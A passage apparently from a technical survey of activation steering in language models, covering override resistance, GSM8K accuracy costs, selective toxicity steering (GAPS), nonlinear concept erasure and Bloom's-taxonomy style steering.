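Bao and colleagues reversed this experiment. The system prompt or vector introduces a concept, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites the user's request to tell the model to avoid it. They tested 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. Prompting was again the easiest method to override. The vectors that were hardest to override were trained with a preference objective and applied at full strength to every token. This result, on a second family of models, suggests that the vector's advantage comes from acting outside the text and has little to do with suppression itself.

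Bao and colleagues also measured how much this firmness reduces accuracy on a small version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with vectors trained on the preference objective.

| Model | No steering | Prompting | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
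| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

A model steered on every token could hardly do maths, although the same vectors score well on AxBench. Reducing the steering factor to 80 or 50 per cent did not remove the trade-off between resistance to the user and accuracy. Applying the vectors to four prompt tokens made the model somewhat less resistant but preserved much more of its accuracy, which Bao and colleagues consider the better balance. Prompting reduced accuracy the least on all three models.

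These vectors introduced a concept into maths answers, so a vector that suppresses one might do less harm. Nobody has measured this for the suppression vectors in the tests above, whose scores include relevance and fluency but not correctness. If a suppression vector reduced accuracy by even a fraction as much, an operator would want to use it only on requests that invite the concept.

### Pushing only where the concept is present

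Several methods from 2026 try to limit the damage by intervening more selectively. *GAPS* (2026) tries to avoid steering activations that are already free of toxicity, since this doesn't make the output less toxic but does move them away from the activations the model normally produces. It decides separately for each neuron (each number in the activation) whether to steer. It skips neurons whose values barely differ between toxic and ordinary text. For each remaining neuron, it fits a bell curve to the values from each kind of text and steers only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve.

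For example, suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with the same spread in both. The curves cross at 1, so the method leaves the neuron alone when its activation is 0.5 and steers it when its activation is 1.5. On Gemma-3, with a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic responses from 6.52 to 3.52 per cent. Adding the two checks reduced it to 0.48 per cent.

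More selective steering could also help AxBench's vectors, but probably by less. In the *GAPS* test, only about one response in fifteen was toxic before steering, so most activations had nothing to remove, and a method that leaves them alone avoids much harm. In Wu and colleagues' suppression tests, every request invites the concept. The toxicity figures also compare steering methods with one another, not with an instruction to avoid toxic language.

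*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) drops the assumption that a concept lies along a straight line. Its method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation and rebuilds it, so that the compressed version lacks the concept and the decoder can add back whichever label the experimenter chooses. To make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, the method keeps the original activation and applies only the change that the decoder has learned, because rebuilding every activation with the non-toxic label would introduce small errors that add up over a long response. Stronger steering still reduced toxicity but made the text worse, a trade-off that subtraction also faces.

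Introducing some styles requires suppressing a habit. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers responses towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new, and scores them on AxBench's scale. Its own method scored 0.764 for "create", 0.950 for "understand" and 1.399 for "evaluate". Every method it tested scored below 0.51 for "remember", where the model has to state a fact and stop. The paper attributes this to the model's default tendency to elaborate, which steering has to suppress.
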